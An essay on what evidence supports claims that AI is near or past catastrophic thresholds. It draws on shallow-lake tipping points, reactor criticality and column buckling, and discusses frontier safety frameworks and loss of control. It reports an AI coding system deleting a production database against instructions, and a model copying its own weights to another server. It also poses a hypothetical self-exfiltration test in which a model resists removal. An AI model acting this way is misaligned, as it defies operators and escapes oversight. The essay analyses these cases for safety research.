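# Evidence standards for claims that AI has reached, or is nearing, a catastrophic threshold

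## What a threshold claim says

A threshold claim is a claim that some measured quantity has passed, is near, or is safely below a level at which severe harm becomes possible or likely. Climate scientists make such claims about ice sheets, engineers make them about cracks in a wing, and in recent years people have begun to make them about artificial intelligence. Some claim that a current model can help a novice build a biological weapon, and others that no existing system comes close to escaping human control. The accuracy of these claims matters because most leading AI developers have published policies under which a model that reaches a stated level gets stronger safeguards or stays unreleased.

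Some of the disagreement is about AI, and some arises because people use "threshold" to mean three different things, which call for different evidence.

### Tipping points, decision thresholds and acceptable risk

A tipping point is a value of a slowly changing condition at which a system shifts abruptly to another state because of its own dynamics. The textbook case is a shallow lake that takes in fertiliser or sewage. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes the feedbacks. In a clear lake, underwater plants hold the sediment down, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae, so the lake can absorb more phosphorus with little visible change. Past some load, algae spread anyway and darken the water, and the plants die for lack of light. Waves and fish then stir up the bare mud, which keeps the water dark. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007),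 in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, studied the long record of Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands and found that the plants had vanished in the late 1960s at phosphorus levels above 0.20 milligrams per litre and had come back only below 0.10. At 0.15, then, the lake could be clear or murky depending on its history.

Supporting a claim of this kind requires evidence of the mechanism, or of two stable states under the same conditions. Such evidence is hard to get even for shallow lakes, the textbook example of a tipping point. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) looked for the two states in data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. They simulated lakes with and without tipping points, and the real lakes matched the simulations without them. In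 the 99 lakes with enough data for five-year averages, phosphorus explained about 83 percent of the variation in algae, which leaves little for a second state to explain. A survey of many lakes doesn't refute the history of a single lake, but if ecologists still argue over the textbook example, a claimed tipping point in a newer and less studied system deserves some suspicion until someone shows the feedback.

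A decision threshold is a level that people choose on a scale, at which they commit to act, whether or not anything changes abruptly there. The cut-off for high blood pressure is an example, because the risk of stroke climbs steadily as pressure rises, with no jump at 140. In 2017 the main American heart associations lowered the cut-off from 140/90 to 130/80, and tens of millions of people acquired a diagnosis without any change in their bodies. Evidence about how steeply risk rises, how much treatment helps and what it costs can show that a cut-off is badly placed, but no measurement can establish a single correct place for it.

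The third meaning is a level of acceptable risk, or how often a society will put up with a given harm. Aviation has the clearest example. Regulators set a permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes. For large passenger aircraft, the customary figure is about one in a billion for each type of failure, so a fleet that flies ten million hours a year may expect one failure of each type per century. Deciding whether one in a billion is low enough requires a value judgment. Engineers can then determine whether a given aircraft meets that limit, because they have decades of records on failure rates and understand how the parts break.

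Mixing up the three leads to bad arguments. Someone who mistakes a decision threshold for a tipping point will expect an abrupt change when a model crosses it, and will feel justified in dismissing the threshold when nothing dramatic happens. The opposite mistake is to treat a tipping point as something a committee can move.

### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

Most AI thresholds are decision thresholds, and most of those are capability thresholds, which developers state in terms of what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Of the twelve frontier safety frameworks that developers had published by December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds, according to the evaluation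 organisation METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). ("Frontier" here means the most capable models of the day.)

The frameworks use these thresholds in if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, gives an example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, then the developer will add security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. Such commitments are attractive because they don't require agreement today on when the danger will arrive. Many frameworks also have a second stage, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Once a model has passed the capability threshold, the developer assesses whether the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough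 to release the model or train it further. Frameworks vary in how firmly they bind developers to these steps.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that a capability threshold is a stand-in for a level of acceptable risk. Safety-critical industries usually judge risk by severity and likelihood, whereas AI developers mostly judge it by what the model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a template for stating a threshold directly in terms of risk: a model may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to do economic damage of size X. The paper considers risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but too hard to evaluate reliably. It therefore advises companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, derive capability thresholds from that, and rely mainly on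 the capability thresholds.

In practice, the frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model can therefore pass a capability threshold without anyone having stated how much more likely a catastrophe has become.

### Loss of control

Some threshold claims involve weapons, a familiar source of harm. Many others involve loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside human control and regaining it is very hard or impossible. This is close to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Other definitions are looser, such as the one in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), where control is lost as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

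The choice of definition can settle a dispute before anyone looks at the evidence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident qualifies on a literal reading of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It doesn't qualify under the international report's definition, because people regained control easily.

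Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They sorted outcomes into "deviation" (harm that is easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable at high cost) and "strict" loss of control (permanent and total, such as extinction). The line between the first two is about 1.4 billion dollars, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment, which makes it a decision threshold. The scheme is useful for separating incidents such as a deleted database from human extinction. But it is less informative than its chart suggests, because the severity and persistence axes both use the same dollar estimate, so the chart in effect ranks scenarios by cost.

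There may be no distinct moment when control over an AI system is lost. Early writers on AI safety treated loss of control as a threshold event, in which a system either remains under control or does not. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that it comes in degrees. Stix and colleagues add that it can happen gradually, so people may be unable to pinpoint when control was lost.

Most importantly for threshold claims, Stix and colleagues found no clear consensus on which capabilities and behavioural tendencies an AI system would need to cause loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level any of them becomes critical. Researchers disagree, for instance, on whether a system that survives and adapts on its own must also be able to copy itself. There is also no agreed way to assess capabilities in combination, and a system that is mediocre at both deception and hacking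 might be more dangerous than one that excels at only one of them. Some developers have thresholds for related abilities, such as automating AI research, but Stix and colleagues observe that these are not framed in terms of loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published three months later, records the same disagreement about the combination and level of capabilities. It also lists two conditions besides capability: a propensity to use the capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity to do so. If that is right, no score on a single capability test can define the threshold for loss of control, because the dangerous level of one ability depends on the others and on where people deploy the system.

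### The parts of a complete claim

A usable standard comes from *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025): a threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model meets it. For that, a claim has to state five things:

- the quantity that someone measures
- the level of that quantity that counts
- the harm that follows, and by what route
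- the system concerned, including its tools and safeguards
- how confident the claimant is

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is one of the more complete examples. The quantity is a model's ability to replace scarce human expertise. The level is reached when a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, where it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The harm is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The measurement remains open. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will decide whether a threshold has been passed, so two careful evaluators could accept the definition and still reach different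 verdicts.

Compare a sentence of the sort that turns up in speeches and headlines: "AI is near the point of no return." It names no quantity and no system. "Near" could mean months or decades. "Point of no return" suggests a tipping point, but the speaker may only mean that things are getting riskier than they would like. Here is one way to make it testable, with invented numbers:

> By the end of 2027, the strongest model of at least one leading developer, using ordinary agent tools, will copy itself to computers outside the developer's control and keep running there for 30 days while a professional security team tries to remove it. It will do so in at least 10 of 20 trials, under rules that outside evaluators set beforehand. The probability of this is 15 percent. A model with this ability could keep operating after its developer tried to withdraw it, and regaining control would be very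 difficult.

People can judge whether this claim is true because it specifies the security team and the 30 days. The looser claim that "AI can copy itself" is true or false depending on what counts as copying. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. It also reports that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

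The rewritten claim also covers less than the original. A model might pass the test but have no tendency to escape. People might also lose control by gradually handing decisions over to AI, which this test would not detect. A claim about this second route would need a different quantity, perhaps the share of some class of decisions that no human reviews.

### Crossed, near and safely below

Even with all five parts in place, the evidence required depends on which side of the line the claim puts the system.

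When the threshold is a capability, the easiest claim to support is that AI has crossed it, because a few convincing demonstrations are enough. A claim that AI is near the threshold requires a measure of distance, whether in months, model generations or points on a test, and some reason to think that the gap will close at a known pace. To support a claim that a model is safely below the threshold, evaluators must show that a serious effort to bring out its best performance still falls short, by a margin large enough to cover whatever the tests missed.

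Developers often cannot make any of the three claims. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a crossing. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. By July 2026, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), multiple developers reported that their evaluations no longer ruled out "high" biological misuse risk. Such a report describes the limits of the tests and does not establish that the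 threshold has been crossed, though the developer may still be right to act as if it had been.

One can claim that a system is safely below a threshold, even without knowing where the threshold is, if the system fails at something that every plausible location requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes roughly this argument about loss of control. Experts disagree on the necessary capabilities, but the scenarios would likely need long stretches of autonomous operation, and the agents of the time reliably failed at longer tasks. The reasoning is sound for the agents it describes, but it will soon be out of date, since the same report estimates that the length of task that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

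Claims that a system is near a threshold often rest on an early-warning indicator, a quantity meant to show that a crossing is close. Three numbers determine how far to trust one. The detection rate is the share of real crossings that the indicator flags in advance. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a crossing that it flags. The base rate is how often crossings occur among all the cases where the indicator is used.

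People tend to forget the base rate, though it can matter more than the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. Suppose evaluators read an indicator on 1,000 systems, of which 10 are about to cross the threshold. With a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the indicator flags 9 of the 10, along with 99 of the other 990, so only one warning in twelve is real. If 500 of the 1,000 were about to cross, nine in ten warnings from the same indicator would be real. The base rate also affects how to interpret the absence of a warning. In the first case, only one of the 892 systems without a warning crosses. Much of that accuracy comes from the base rate, since 99 percent of the systems were never going to cross.

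Doctors can estimate all three numbers for blood pressure from large groups of patients. There are no past crossings to count for loss of control in the severe sense, so nobody has measured a detection rate for any indicator of it, and any base rate is a guess.

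## When data from below a threshold can locate it

If a threshold has never been crossed, anyone who claims it is near has to estimate its location from data gathered below it. This is sometimes possible, but only if the threshold is identifiable, meaning that no other location fits the data equally well. Often two models with very different thresholds both fit all the measurements so far, and choosing between them is then a guess, however precise the resulting number looks.

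Sometimes the problem is the set-up. If a parent always holds the baby on the bathroom scale, repeated weighings can't reveal the baby's weight, because a heavier baby with a lighter parent would give the same reading. Statisticians call this structural non-identifiability. More often the data are too noisy or come from the wrong range, which is called practical non-identifiability. This can happen even when the set-up is sound. According to *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021), structural identifiability guarantees practical identifiability only with an infinite amount of noise-free data.

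### A ceiling that early growth hides

Many things, from bacteria to the sales of a new product, grow in proportion to their own size until they approach a ceiling. The standard model is the logistic curve. If growth starts from 1 and the ceiling is K, the size after time t is

N(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−t))

Here t is time, measured in units in which unhindered growth multiplies the size by e (about 2.7). Without a ceiling, the size would be e^t. Finding a ceiling from early data is the same kind of problem as finding a tipping point, although the two are different things.

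| Growth times | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 55 | 52 | 36 |
| 6 | 403 | 288 | 80 |

After two growth times, the three curves lie within about 6 percent of each other. If measurements may be off by 10 percent, an observer can't yet tell a ceiling of 100 from no ceiling. Two growth times later, the ceiling of 100 is obvious, but the ceiling of 1,000 is still hidden. As a rule of thumb, a curve that has reached a given fraction of its ceiling falls short of exponential growth by about the same fraction. With 10 percent noise, then, a ceiling stays hidden until the curve reaches about a tenth of it.

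Telling the curves apart is harder in practice, because the observer has to estimate the growth rate from the same data. An exponential that grows 3 percent more slowly also reaches 6.9 after two growth times, and until then it stays within 1.5 percent of the curve with the ceiling of 100. Averaging measurements reduces the noise, but separating curves this close would take a great many of them.

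*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fitted logistic curves to data from the early and middle stages of growth and found an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. Intervening early doesn't help much either. In the simulated experiments in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025), temporarily raising or lowering the ceiling early gave less information than doing so later, because the ceiling hardly affects early growth.

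The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled every seven months, and this trend is ambiguous in the same way. An exponential would fit it whether task length has no ceiling or one far above present levels, so the trend alone can't show whether a ceiling exists.

### Likelihood profiles and one-sided bounds

A likelihood profile shows how precisely the data locate the threshold. To draw one, an analyst fixes the threshold at some value, adjusts the rest of the model to fit the data as well as possible, and records how good the fit is. The analyst repeats this for many values and plots the results. The confidence interval contains the values whose best fit is at or above a cut-off.

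*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (2012) illustrates the shapes a profile can take. A flat profile means that every threshold value fits the data equally well. A profile that peaks and falls steeply on both sides confines the threshold to a finite range. A profile that falls on one side and levels off on the other bounds the threshold only on the side where it falls.

Early growth produces this last shape. Suppose an analyst who knows the growth rate takes one measurement after two growth times and gets 7.2, with a standard error of 10 percent. The best-fitting ceiling is about 243. The analyst can reject ceilings below about 23 at the usual 95 percent level, because they would put the curve too low. But every ceiling above 243 fits nearly as well as 243 does, and so does a curve with no ceiling, so the confidence interval runs from 23 to infinity. *An easy and efficient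 approach for testing identifiability of parameters* (2017) describes the general case, in which there is a unique best fit but the interval is infinite. Reporting only the 243 would badly mislead readers.

Showing that a system is safely below a threshold requires a lower bound on where the threshold is. Data from below often supply one, if only because the system has come this far without tipping. Showing that the threshold is near requires an upper bound, which the data can supply only if their trend already curves in a way that a more distant threshold could not explain.

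### A tipping point that data can locate

The simplest tipping point is the fold (or saddle-node bifurcation), where a stable state and an unstable one meet and vanish. The system is like a ball in a valley beside a ridge. As an outside condition c rises, the valley gets shallower and the ridge comes closer, until at a critical value c* both disappear and the ball rolls away. A nudged ball rolls back slowly in a shallow valley, so slow recovery is a sign that the fold is approaching. For a fold, the recovery rate also gives the distance from c to c*.

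In its simplest form, the state x of the system obeys

dx/dt = (c* − c) − x²

The stable state is x = √(c* − c). Small displacements from it shrink at a rate λ = 2√(c* − c), which is the recovery rate. Squaring both sides gives

λ² = 4(c* − c)

So the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero exactly at the threshold. Let the true threshold be 10, and suppose an observer who doesn't know this measures recovery at three values of c:

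| c | λ | λ² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.90 | 24 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 16 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 8 |

The square drops by 8 at each step, so it will reach zero at c = 10, and the observer can locate the threshold without taking measurements near it.

If the observer extends λ itself instead of its square, a straight line through the first two points reaches zero at about 15. Adding the third point lowers the estimate only to about 13.6, even though the best straight line passes within 2.5 percent of every point. With a little noise, these measurements couldn't show whether λ or its square follows a straight line. The equation gives the reason for using the square, so the form of the curve has to come from theory.

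Ghadami, Gourgou and Epureanu (2018), in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, made a forecast of this kind for living yeast. Yeast cells feeding on sucrose depend on substances that their neighbours produce, so a population that gets too thin dies out. Each day the researchers diluted the culture and carried over only a fraction of it, which acts like a death rate. They started populations at various densities, watched them recover at dilution factors of 1,200 and 1,300, and worked out where recovery would stop. (They extended the recovery rate without squaring it. That is correct for their method, because they compared rates at the same population density, and those change in a nearly straight line.)

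The researchers forecast that the yeast would collapse at a dilution factor of 1,582. In direct tests it survived at 1,400 and went extinct at 1,600, so the forecast fell in the right interval. A growth model that the researchers fitted to their measurements gave a lower figure, about 1,505. The forecast is impressive for one based on measurements at only two dilution factors, but if 1,505 is right, someone relying on it would have wrongly thought the yeast could survive at 1,550. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing from earlier experiments that the system collapses through a fold.

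### What the extrapolation depends on

Data from below a threshold can locate it only if the form of the system's response to the driving condition is known, that condition has been measured, the data include points close enough to the threshold, and the same process continues to govern the system.

The form is easy to get wrong, because the straight line holds only near a fold. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, compared this case with two other simple models. Extending the line from distant data always predicts the threshold too early in one, which has two stable states separated by a hump, and always too late in the other, a model of sea ice. Extending the line can even predict a threshold that doesn't exist. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe systems whose recovery slows and then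 speeds up again as they pass smoothly from one state to another.

It also matters which part of the system people observe. Lohmann built a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry heat northward, in which water sinks in two regions. In one scenario the whole circulation collapses at once, yet the flow into one of the regions gives no warning. Other quantities in the model imply different dates for the collapse. Earlier studies that predicted tipping of the real circulation, and of the Greenland ice sheet, implicitly assumed that whatever they measured had followed the equation for a fold throughout the historical record. Lohmann's model can't show that those predictions are wrong, but it does show how much they depend on that assumption.

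Analysts need to measure the driving condition because otherwise they can only plot the squared recovery rate against time. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) extrapolates such a plot to forecast whether a system will tip within a set period. This works if the condition changes at a steady rate. Suppose c has reached 8 in the example above and is rising by 1 a year, so the line forecasts tipping in two years. If the rise speeds up to 2 a year, the system will tip in one year, and if c stops rising, it will never tip. An analyst who records c can update the forecast at once instead of waiting for the change to show up in the recovery rates.

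How close to the threshold the measurements must be depends on the noise. In the worked example, a 10 percent error in the later of two recovery rates can move the estimated threshold down to 8.3 or up to 14.3 if the measurements are at c = 4 and 6. If they are at 4 and 8, the estimate stays between 9.5 and 10.7. Detecting that a threshold is approaching is easier than locating it. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) tested a method that uses another sign of a nearby fold, the growth of random fluctuations. The method detected the coming fold in all 100 simulated runs. In one run it also placed the threshold at 3.185, close to the true 3.079, but in others the estimate could be far off.

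If the process is redesigned halfway through, the early data points describe a system that no longer exists. This is a particular worry with AI, where developers keep changing their methods and analysts argue over whether trends have broken.

The start-up of a nuclear reactor meets all four conditions, but loss of control over AI so far does not. Nobody has derived an equation for how control would fail, and it isn't clear what to plot on the horizontal axis because researchers disagree about which capabilities matter. The threshold could still be close, but we don't yet have a sound way to find it by extending a trend line.

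### Shocks, speed and hidden drivers

Even a correct value of c* may not be where the system tips.

A shock can tip a system before it reaches the threshold, which is known as noise-induced tipping. In the fold example, the ridge lies at x = −√(c* − c), so its distance from the stable state is 2√(c* − c), or 4.9 at c = 4 and 2.8 at c = 8. A sudden push of 3 towards the ridge would not tip the system at c = 4 but would at c = 8, even though the threshold is at c = 10. Boettiger and colleagues point out that this kind of tipping becomes more likely as conditions worsen, and that it can happen without the system slowing down first.

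The gap between the threshold and the actual tipping can be large. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) fitted the fold to an ice-core record of a past climate shift, using only data from before a cut-off date. Because the climate drifted slowly compared with the noise, the median date for noise to tip the system came 11,000 years before the median date for reaching the threshold. The paper cautions that the shift may not have been a fold.

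In rate-induced tipping, a condition changes too fast for the system to follow, and the system moves to another state even though the condition has passed no critical value. Similarly, someone can carry a full glass of water on a tray to any place in a room, but a sudden jerk will spill it at any spot. Looking for c* is pointless in such cases, because the danger lies in exceeding a critical speed of change.

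Fast change can also delay tipping. Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, ran air through a metre-long tube containing an electrically heated mesh. With enough heat, the air starts to oscillate violently, a phenomenon that can destroy rocket engines. When the researchers raised the power in small steps and let the tube settle each time, the oscillations began at about 600 watts. When they raised the voltage quickly and continuously, the oscillations began at a power about 470 watts higher. When they raised it even faster, the oscillations began only after the increase had ended. Faster increases also left less time between the warning and the start of the oscillations.

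During the fast run, then, a tube at 900 watts was quiet even though it was already far past its threshold. This weakens the inference that a system's threshold must lie above its current level because it has not tipped yet. Under rapid change, the system may have passed the threshold without showing it. *Tipping points near a delayed saddle node bifurcation with periodic forcing* (2014) notes that whether a system tips early or late depends on how fast the condition drifts compared with the strength of the noise.

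An unmeasured driver can move the threshold. *Tipping point arises earlier under a multiple-stressor scenario* reports an experiment in which zebra mussels lived for two months in water with different amounts of fertiliser. Without added salt, deaths began to climb at 70 grams. Among mussels that also received a weekly dose of salt water, the first break in the trend came at about 27 grams. The comparison is imperfect, because deaths in the salted group fell between 30 and 90 grams before rising a second time, and a change of slope is weaker evidence than a jump to a new state. Still, someone who had tested only fertiliser, without salt, would have wrongly called 50 grams safe for places where seawater enters.

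In the fold example, suppose a hidden driver lowers c* from 10 to 7 just after the measurements at c = 4 and 6. Extending the line through those points still gives a threshold of 10, but the system collapses at 7. The forecast would have been correct if the hidden driver had changed in step with c all along, because the measured trend would then have included its effect.

### Thresholds in pooled field experiments

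Pooling data from many systems might get around these difficulties, because some of the systems should already be past their thresholds. In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues tried this with 36 collections of published results, which together held 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and the loss of species. Many of the experiments had applied more pressure than natural ecosystems face today.

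In 23 of the 36 collections, responses changed as pressure grew. No collection showed the two separate groups of responses that one would expect from two alternative states, and only three showed a shift in the spread of responses that fitted a threshold. When the team ran its tests on simulated data with thresholds built in, fairly modest random variation was enough to hide them. So the study is better evidence that thresholds are hard to detect in such data than that they are rare, and Hillebrand and colleagues later described their main conclusion that way. They also argued that ecologists should stop expecting thresholds to guide the management of global change.

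Critics replied in the same journal that pooling blurs thresholds. If ten lakes each collapse completely at a different level of pollution, their average declines in ten small steps and no threshold is visible. They cited well-documented abrupt shifts in individual ecosystems but agreed that it is hard to predict where a particular threshold lies. *Special feature*, an overview of studies of long-term ecological records, adds that sediments record many past reorganisations of ecosystems, which short experiments would miss.

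Hillebrand and colleagues answered that a list of known shifts doesn't show how common such shifts are, because a study that finds no threshold is hard to publish. *Detecting thresholds of ecological change in the Anthropocene* (Spake, Barajas-Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the wider dispute and concluded that whether and where researchers find a threshold depends partly on the area and period they study and on their statistical method.

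The critics are probably right about averaging, but a threshold in a new system would still be hard to locate. If ten lakes collapse at ten different levels, knowing the levels for nine gives only a rough idea of the level for the tenth.

The two sides also disagree about whether a threshold is useful if nobody can locate it. The critics cite experiments in which people sharing a resource limited their use once they knew a threshold existed. Hillebrand and colleagues reply that the participants knew this for certain, whereas people managing real ecosystems rarely do. They also worry that limits turn into targets, noting that governments tend to set fishing quotas near the top of the range that scientists give for a sustainable catch.

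## Fields that predict a threshold before reaching it

Engineers in some fields routinely estimate where a threshold lies from measurements taken below it. Reactor operators do this for criticality when they load a new core, and structural engineers do it for the load at which a column buckles. Flight-test crews do it, less reliably, for the airspeed at which a wing begins to flutter destructively.

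### Bringing a reactor to criticality

A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one fission (the splitting of an atom) cause further fissions. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Below k = 1, every chain dies out. At k = 1, the reactor is critical, and the reaction sustains itself. Operators want to reach this point, but going far past it unexpectedly is dangerous.

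To see how close they are, operators put a small neutron source in the core and count neutrons with a detector. Each source neutron leads to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. The total per source neutron is the multiplication:

M = 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

M is hard to extrapolate because it grows without limit as k approaches 1. But its inverse, 1/M = 1 − k, falls to zero at the critical point, and it falls in a straight line if every unit of fuel adds the same amount to k. Theory predicts that 1/M, like the squared recovery rate of a fold, reaches zero at the threshold.

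Suppose operators add fuel and get these counts:

| Fuel added | Counts per second | 1/M (relative to the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 500 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The last column is the first count divided by the current one. Plotted against fuel, a line through its first two values reaches zero at 100 units, and the later values fall on the same line. Each time the gap to 100 units halves, the count doubles.

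Enrico Fermi's team used this method in 1942 to build CP-1, the first reactor. They measured neutrons with indium foils as they stacked layers of uranium, and according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021), a plot of the measurements clearly predicted the layer at which the pile would go critical. *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors* (Bays, Jaradat and colleagues, 2024) found the same method in the start-up records of every reactor design it surveyed.

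The plot can correct a detailed calculation. The designers of Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor calculated that it would go critical with 16 columns of fuel, give or take one. It took 19, partly because they had misjudged the impurities in the graphite. The operators relied on the counts, which depend on what is actually in the core.

### When the line bends

*Fundamental-mode sources in approach-to-critical experiments* notes that in practice the plot is usually a curve. If the curve drops steeply and then levels off, early extrapolations put the critical point too low, and the operators only go more slowly than necessary. If it starts out flat and drops late, early extrapolations put the critical point too high, and the operators may add too much fuel. Zsolnay (2020), in *Critical and Subcritical Experiments Using the Training Nuclear Reactor*, attributes the second, dangerous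 shape to two causes, loading the most effective fuel elements last and placing the detector where it barely registers the first few.

Suppose the detector in the example stands too close to the source and picks up an extra 400 neutrons per second that never passed through the fuel. The counts become 500, 600, 900 and 1,400, and extrapolating from the first two puts criticality at 300 units, three times the true value. This is why Zsolnay puts the detector on the far side of the core from the source. At Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor in Colorado, the detectors outside the core mostly registered neutrons from its outer part. When operators withdrew the inner and outer control rods unevenly, the plot took the dangerous shape, and the plant had to restrict how they moved the rods.

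Operators also protect themselves by limiting the size of each step. In Zsolnay's exercise, students withdraw a control rod by only a third or a quarter of the predicted remaining distance, then measure and predict again. *Critical Experiment Training at Sandia* (Harms, 2011) uses half. Under either rule, the step from 50 to 80 units in the table would have been too large.

The chosen fraction determines how wrong a prediction can be before a step overshoots. With a limit of one half, a step overshoots only if the true remainder is less than half the predicted one. A worked example in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993) comes close to that. The count rises from 50 to 55 per second after the operator withdraws the rod 2 inches, which would put the critical point at 22 inches. Later readings put it at about 13. Moving the rod half the predicted remainder would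 take it to 12 inches, just short of critical, and moving it two thirds would take it past. With the badly placed detector, even a quarter of the predicted remainder would overshoot, so the rule can't make up for a seriously misleading instrument.

Operators must also wait between steps for the count to settle, which takes longer the closer the reactor is to critical, according to *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*. An operator who reads the count too soon gets a number that is too low and thinks the reactor is further from critical than it is.

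In a training exercise at Sandia National Laboratories, the crew used neutron counts at 836 and 895 fuel rods to predict that the reactor would go critical at 1,011 rods. As they added rods, their prediction rose to 1,033, then 1,054, and finally 1,058. The true value was about 1,060. Everyone left the reactor room before each count, and afterwards the operators drained the water from the tank and dropped the safety rods.

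In another Sandia exercise, the line predicted a threshold that didn't exist. The crew brought two halves of a core together in water, closing the gap by one row of fuel rods at a time. The neutron count had risen nineteenfold by the time the gap was three rows wide, and the line predicted criticality at 2.7 rows. But the count fell at two rows, and it had dropped by more than 90 percent once the gap was closed. Water in the gap had been slowing the neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fissions, and closing the gap pushed that water out.

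The method protects crews only if they follow it. *Criticality Accidents* describes a reactor mock-up in which the crew installed a block of neutron-slowing material all at once instead of piece by piece. They then moved the core into place without taking the usual measurements, and an accident followed.

### The Southwell plot

A slender column stays almost straight as the load on it grows, then bows sideways near a critical load. Engineers can find this load by buckling the column, but that is an expensive way to test an aircraft part. In 1932 the British engineer Richard Southwell showed how to find the critical load from small deflections.

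The method relies on the fact that no real column is perfectly straight. If a is the initial bow at the middle, P the load and P* the critical load, the extra deflection v is

v = aP / (P* − P)

Thomas Young had derived this relationship in 1807. Rearranging it gives

v = P* × (v/P) − a

If an engineer plots v against v/P, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the critical load, so the engineer can find that load without knowing a.

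Suppose a column deflects by 0.25 millimetres under a load of 20 kilonewtons and by 1 millimetre under 50. Between the two readings, the deflection v rises by 0.75, and v/P, the deflection divided by the load, rises by 0.0075, from 0.0125 to 0.02. The slope of v against v/P is therefore 100, so the column will buckle at 100 kilonewtons, twice the highest load the engineer has applied.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the engineer misreads the first deflection as 0.27 millimetres, the predicted load rises to 112 kilonewtons. With the same misreading, taking the second reading at 80 kilonewtons instead of 50 would lower the prediction to 102, but would bring the column closer to failure.

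The line is exact only for structures whose deflection would grow without limit at a definite load. In other cases, such as a column whose material gives way first, the plot usually overestimates the critical load, though seldom by much. In plates and frames the estimate can be too high or too low, depending on how the structure behaves after it begins to buckle.

### Flutter and sudden onset

Flutter is a vibration of a wing or tail that draws energy from the passing air. After a disturbance, vibrations die away below the flutter speed and grow above it, often until the structure breaks. Damping is the rate at which vibrations die away. It reaches zero at the flutter speed, so it looks like a natural counterpart to 1/M.

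*A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes the usual flutter test. The crew holds a steady speed, shakes the structure and measures the damping. Engineers extrapolate the damping trend to judge whether the next, slightly higher speed is safe. They stop when damping falls to a set level, often 3 percent, or when the aircraft reaches the top of its intended speed range. *Prediction of Critical Aeroelastic Damping Using Dynamic Eigen Decomposition of Sensor Measurements* (Kim, 2026) reports that manufacturers still extrapolate damping this way when they certify aircraft.

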